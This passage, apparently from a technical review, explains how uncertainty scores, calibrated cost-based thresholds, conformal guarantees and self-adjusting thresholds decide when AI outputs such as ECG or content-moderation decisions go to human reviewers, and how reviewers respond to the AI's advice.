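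| Original scores (visual, logical, contextual) | Original mean | Adjusted mean | Dispersion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Accepted |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 | Rejected for disagreement |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 | Rejected for disagreement |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Rejected for low confidence |

The first three rows have the same original mean, so a rule based on the mean alone would accept them all. An objection from the visual judge counts slightly more than one from the logical judge. Sinha and colleagues state that the adjustment never changes the mean, but this holds only when all the λ values are equal. Otherwise, the adjustment preserves the mean weighted by λ.

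Across six image benchmarks, choosing reasoning steps with this method gave an average accuracy of 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.3 per cent without checking. Choosing by the mean of the same judges' scores gave 68.7 per cent, and choosing by the minimum gave 66.9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the judges, and the treatment of disagreement added about 1.5 points over the mean.

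Dispersion alone is a modest sign of error. Its AUROC for detecting steps from chains with wrong answers was 0.65 and 0.66 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for the plain variance of the original scores. On the first benchmark, 62 per cent of accepted steps came from chains with correct answers, compared with 54 per cent of steps with a high mean but high dispersion and 27 per cent of the few steps that failed both checks.

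The thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. On one benchmark, almost removing the confidence threshold raised accuracy from 59 to 69 per cent, while 0.6 was the best setting tested on the other five. The chosen λ values also gave the highest accuracy in every sensitivity test on three benchmarks, so fresh data would test them more fairly. The judges are copies of one model, so they may all give the same mistake a high score, resulting in a high mean and low dispersion.

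Dispersion makes sense here because every judge rates the same step on the same scale. It would mean little across HetMedAgent's three signals, because a conflict of 0.28 and a coherence signal of 0.35 measure different things. A hospital could calculate the mean and dispersion of several models' probabilities for the same diagnosis and report them separately.

### How to test a composite

A fair test of a composite would go as follows:

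1. Divide the cases with known answers into two parts, keeping all of a patient's cases in the same part.
2. Use the first part for every choice, including the scaling, the weights, the thresholds and which single signal is best.
3. On the second part, have the composite and the best single signal escalate the same number of cases, and count the errors that each leaves unreviewed.
4. Repeat the count for each modality and give confidence intervals.

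Both rules must also score the same answers, which was not always so in the UNO-Bench study.

Comparing rules at equal coverage prevents one from looking better merely because it escalates more or fewer cases. A hospital that can review a fifth of its cases should compare the rules at that review rate, since a rule that does better there may do worse at other rates. The rules should also require similar amounts of computation, or the report should state how much each requires. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), for example, separates scores that need one model call from those that combine ten.

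Comparing a combined score with its best single signal is a stricter test than comparing it with random selection or no escalation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* applies the same standard to self-verification, judging its practical value by what it adds to the signals already available from the model's output. A combined score that only matches its best signal may still be worth having if it is more stable across models, but showing this requires testing it on several models.

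Results for each modality matter because a signal can work in one and fail in another. Gemini's self-consistency, for example, worked on vision questions but failed on audio questions. A logistic model fitted to both kinds of question together could learn a weight that suits the images but makes the ranking of audio answers worse. Detecting this takes a lot of data. If a hospital has 90 known errors, with 30 in each of three modalities, then under the normal model, adding an independent second signal would result in a clinician seeing about two more of the 30 errors in each modality.

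## Using the score to decide when a person should review

Suppose a cardiologist's review costs $50, and an error that reaches the patient costs $1,000 on average. If an answer has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, releasing it has an expected cost of $80, so a review is cheaper. At 3 per cent, the expected cost is only $30, and the hospital does better to release the answer. The two options cost the same when

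P(wrong) × cost of an error = cost of a review

which here means a probability of 5 per cent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same rule for confidence. The system should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error), here 0.95, and any other threshold costs more on average. If an error cost only $200, the hospital should review only answers with more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. One model may therefore need several thresholds, depending on the question.

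Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds r, the share of answers that are still wrong after review:

review if P(wrong) > r + cost of a review / cost of an error

If r is 2 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from 5 to 7 per cent. If the right-hand side reaches 1, review is never worth its cost.

### Why the score must be calibrated first

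The rule requires a probability of error, and most uncertainty scores are not probabilities. The ten invented answers in the first section had uncertainty scores from 0.01 to 0.10, and the four with the highest scores were wrong. The scores ranked the answers perfectly but were far too low to use as probabilities. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.25. No score exceeds it, so the system releases all four errors, which costs as much as 16 reviews. Reviewing the four wrong answers would cost only four.

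HetMedAgent's score has the opposite problem at a strict threshold, where it would send too many cases for review. The average conflict of 0.279 alone adds 0.093 to the total, so a threshold of 0.05 would escalate a typical case even if the specialists were fully confident and the reasoning perfectly coherent. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns clinical questions into database queries and, for this reason, calibrates its confidence before applying a cost-based threshold.

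Another option is to try several thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Bachar and colleagues did this for content moderation, using a fifth of their training data. They estimated that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, so a review is worthwhile only if the model is more than 64 per cent likely to be wrong. But their formula adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the cost of every caught one, which counts the benefit of catching an error twice and lowers the break-even point to 32 per cent.

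For GPT-4o mini on text, the published F1 scores are consistent with a test set of 900 answers, 150 of them wrong. On those numbers, the trained predictor sent 148 answers to a person for review and caught 105 of the errors. The table counts each missed error as 1 and each review as 0.64.

| Policy | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 45 | 140 |
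| Best token measure | 331 | 33 | 245 |

The predictor is still much cheaper than the token measure, but it saves only about 7 per cent compared with no review. The published costs, $38 and $127, suggest a saving of 70 per cent. Review would be far more worthwhile in a hospital where an error costs 20 times as much as a review.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A hospital may prefer to set a limit on errors, for example that at most 5 per cent of the answers it releases without review are wrong. It can test a threshold on past cases with known answers. If the true error rate among accepted cases were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. So if 59 accepted cases contain no errors, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. With one error, it needs 93 accepted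 cases for the same conclusion, and with two errors it needs 124. For a limit of 1 per cent, it needs 299 accepted cases without an error.

Only accepted cases count towards the test, so a system that escalates a fifth of its cases needs about 74 labelled cases to get 59 accepted ones. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best increases the risk that one passes by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5 per cent risk of a false pass equally among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each would need 104 accepted cases without an error. Alternatively, the hospital can choose a threshold using one set of cases and test only that threshold on another.

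Conformal methods use labelled cases to set such limits without assuming any particular distribution of scores. They do assume exchangeability, which means that past and future cases could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses this assumption to control errors among the cases in which a system trusts its model, even with few labelled cases.

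One standard conformal method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate among accepted answers does not always meet this requirement, because a stricter threshold can remove more correct answers than wrong ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes alternatives, including methods based on confidence bounds like the one above. All of these guarantees apply to groups of cases and, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out, do not establish that a particular prediction is reliable.

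A strict limit can leave few cases for the system to decide. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method on claims that an object was present in a photograph. Half the claims were false. When the first score is borderline, the method can examine up to five enlarged sections of the image. The table gives the share of claims that the open model LLaVA-1.5 could accept under each limit, with 90 per cent confidence that the limit holds.

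| Limit on errors | One look at the image | Extra looks at borderline claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

Extra looks helped at the two looser error limits but made results worse at 5 per cent, because choosing among more policies required a stricter correction. When the researchers set the threshold on the original scores and then applied it to scores raised by extra looks, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data. A hospital that adds a second model or more samples to its score must therefore reset the threshold using the new score.

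When a score ranks outputs more accurately, fewer of them need to be withheld to meet a guarantee. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a new score based on the model's own signals reduced the share of image descriptions withheld by LLaVA-1.5 from 57 to 25 per cent under the same type of guarantee.

Choosing a threshold from a small labelled set is risky even when no formal guarantee is required. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge model that passes uncertain comparisons to GPT-6. A threshold chosen from 48 labelled pairs lost more than 2 percentage points of accuracy in 40 per cent of random draws. A more cautious rule reduced that risk to 5.2 per cent with 96 pairs, but typically passed 32 per cent of cases to GPT-6. With 384 pairs, the risk fell to 2.9 per cent and the share of cases passed on fell to 13 per cent.

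### HetMedAgent's self-adjusting threshold

HetMedAgent starts with a threshold of 0.5 and changes it after each escalated case. If the clinician accepts the system's decision, the threshold rises by 0.001, and if the clinician changes the decision, it falls by 0.001. When clinicians change a share q of escalated decisions, the average movement per escalated case is

0.001 × (1 − q) − 0.001 × q = 0.001 × (1 − 2q)

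This is zero only when q is one half. If a higher threshold leaves a harder set of cases, q rises with the threshold, and the threshold settles where clinicians change half of the escalated decisions. If they change fewer than half at every setting, the threshold keeps rising until the system escalates nothing. It then stays there, because only escalated cases can change it.

This calculation does not include the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose clinicians review 100 escalated cases and correct the system's decision in 40 of them. At the costs used earlier, the reviews cost $5,000 and prevent $40,000 of harm. The threshold still rises by 0.02, so the system will escalate fewer cases.

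Unequal steps would move the balance point. Raising the threshold by 0.001 after an acceptance and lowering it by 0.019 after a change would balance when reviewers change 5 per cent of escalated cases. That rate is still an average over all escalated cases, whereas the cost rule depends on the cases at the threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work scale the threshold by the severity of the condition, which would account for harm more directly.

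Unequal steps would not help with errors in cases that nobody reviews. If a new ECG machine causes a hundred misreadings that score below the threshold, the threshold doesn't move. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) also adjusts its thresholds using only feedback from cases where the models abstain. A hospital can find these errors by reviewing a random sample of accepted cases. If it accepts 500 cases a month and checks 5 per cent of them, it will have checked 59 in less than three months.

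Wang and colleagues simulated the self-adjusting threshold by running their 613 test cases in random order. The system escalated 97 cases, down from 114 with the fixed threshold. With 97 updates, the threshold could not have moved by more than 0.097. It must have been above 0.5 at times for the system to escalate fewer cases, so by those points clinicians had accepted more decisions than they had changed. The run was probably too short for the threshold to settle, since a rise of 0.05 would take 250 escalated cases if clinicians changed 40 per cent of decisions.

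The simulation used the true labels in place of clinicians, so every wrong decision counted as changed. Real clinicians miss some errors, and each miss raises the threshold as if the system had been right. If they corrected 80 per cent of wrong decisions and changed none of the correct ones, the threshold would settle where 62.5 per cent of escalated decisions were wrong.

### Sorting cases by agreement in conclusion and reasoning

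The way models disagree may also indicate whether a case needs human review, but a single threshold treats all uncertainty alike. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, studied such disagreement in content moderation. They gave GPT-5.4 Nano five prompts, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each version decided whether to keep or remove a post and justified its decision in writing.

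The versions agreed on the conclusion if at least four of the five made the same decision. They agreed in their reasoning if the average cosine similarity between their justifications was at least 0.72. These two criteria give four patterns, which the researchers compared with how much human annotators had disagreed about the same 1,000 posts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the correlation between the models' disagreement signal and human disagreement within each pattern.

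| Reasoning | Conclusion | Posts | Average human disagreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Similar reasoning with different conclusions was the best predictor of human disagreement. In one example, all the versions identified degrading language about a group in a political complaint. Those focused on harm and community norms recommended removing it, while those focused on free expression and the law recommended keeping it. More facts might not settle such a case, so it makes sense for a person to decide.

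The table also gives a reason to be careful about the paper's suggestion that posts with similar reasoning and the same conclusion are candidates for automation. People disagreed about these posts much more than about posts where the models reached the same conclusion for different reasons, although the figure is uncertain because it is based on only 41 posts. Sending a person every post on which the models reached different conclusions would also be impractical, because that would be 762 of the 1,000 posts.

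When it used all four patterns, the method identified the quarter of posts on which people disagreed most with an AUROC of 0.72. Vote counts alone gave 0.66, and differences between justifications alone gave 0.68. A classifier trained on 200 labelled posts reached 0.73. The method's advantage over justification differences disappeared when all five versions had the same prompt, so it depended on the different perspectives and not just on having more answers.

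These results concern disagreement among people, which is not the same as error. Annotators may disagree because a post is unclear or lacks context, and they may also agree on a wrong answer. Nobody has tested the approach in a hospital, but it seems better suited there to judgement calls, such as whether to admit a patient with known findings, than to reading the rhythm on an ECG.

### What reviewers do with separate advice

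Once a case reaches a person, the display can affect whether they find the error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications, an asking price and advice from GPT-5.1.

Participants saw one of four displays. One gave only the overall advice, and another also gave separate advice based on the photographs and on the specifications. The other two were the same displays with written explanations added. The overall advice was right on 75 per cent of listings both when the photograph and specification advice agreed and when they differed, so agreement was no evidence that the overall advice was correct.

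Showing the separate advice raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.11, 95 per cent interval 0.96 to 1.28). Explanations raised it by 2.9 points (odds ratio 1.16, one-sided p = 0.025). The small overall effect of separate advice hides a larger change in behaviour:

| Advice from the two modalities | Participants' response | Overall advice only | Separate advice also shown |
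|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Same | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Different | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Different | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the modalities agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose because the advice was usually right, but they caught fewer of its errors. Seeing the modalities disagree had almost no effect. Explanations also raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice.

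Agreement may be informative in real systems, and trained clinicians may use it better. The participants also received no feedback to help them learn what disagreement meant. Still, the result is a reason not to present agreement as reassurance, especially when one model produces all the advice, as GPT-5.1 did here. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate advice only when the modalities conflict and explaining what the conflict implies for reliability.

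The experiment also shows how much the value of review depends on the reviewer. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8 per cent with the simplest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, so participants would have done better by always following the advice. They overrode about 39 per cent of wrong advice and 28 per cent of correct advice. If d is the share of wrong answers that reviewers correct and f is the share of correct answers that they spoil, review reduces errors only when

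P(wrong) > f / (d + f)

For these participants, that is about 42 per cent, before counting the time they spend reviewing. A cardiologist reading an ECG should do far better, but a hospital needs to measure both rates instead of assuming that a reviewed answer is correct.

Reviewers with these rates would also stop HetMedAgent's self-adjusting threshold from working. They would change at most 39 per cent of escalated decisions, even if all of those decisions were wrong, so the threshold would tend to rise until the system escalated nothing.

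### Capacity, time and changing conditions

The delay from extra samples is usually a bigger problem than the expense. HetMedAgent costs about one cent per case, so running it ten times instead of once would add about nine cents. The extra runs would pay for themselves if they avoided one unnecessary $50 review in about 550 cases. But ten runs in sequence would take four and a half minutes, which may be too long for a patient with chest pain. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait if the hardware allows it.

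Reviewers often don't have time for every case the cost rule flags. If it flags 200 and cardiologists can review only 60, the hospital has to rank them. Ranking by the probability of error alone can waste reviews. If a tracing is too blurred for a cardiologist to read, the AI's answer may well be wrong, but review won't help because the patient needs a new tracing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by the chance of error, the harm, the cost of review and whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. On its benchmark, this left less risk after review than ranking by error probability alone, although the result depends on assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

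Delays in expert review can also cause problems. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system in which escalated cases join a queue and the correct answer to each becomes available only after an expert has dealt with it. A busy department therefore learns about a new problem late, and may already have released many similar cases by then. Sending cases to a stronger model instead of a person would shorten the queue, but that model may repeat the original mistake with high confidence.

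Reviewers' accuracy can change over time, for instance as they tire or gain experience. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that predicts such changes when deciding which images to pass on. Even without feedback on the reviewer's decisions, it scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than a method that ignored the changes. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the pattern seen in training.

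A guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones. A new ECG machine, a different group of patients or an update to the model can break that assumption and invalidate the guarantee. The hospital then has to collect new labelled cases and test the threshold again.

The threshold also has to be tested on each modality separately, because it can meet its error limit on average while exceeding it in one modality. For example, Gemini's wrong audio answers would have been slightly more likely than its correct ones to pass a threshold on self-consistency. Patient groups need separate tests too. Even if HetMedAgent had accepted all 47 test cases from patients aged 85 or over and made no mistakes, its true error rate in this group could still be as high as 6.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
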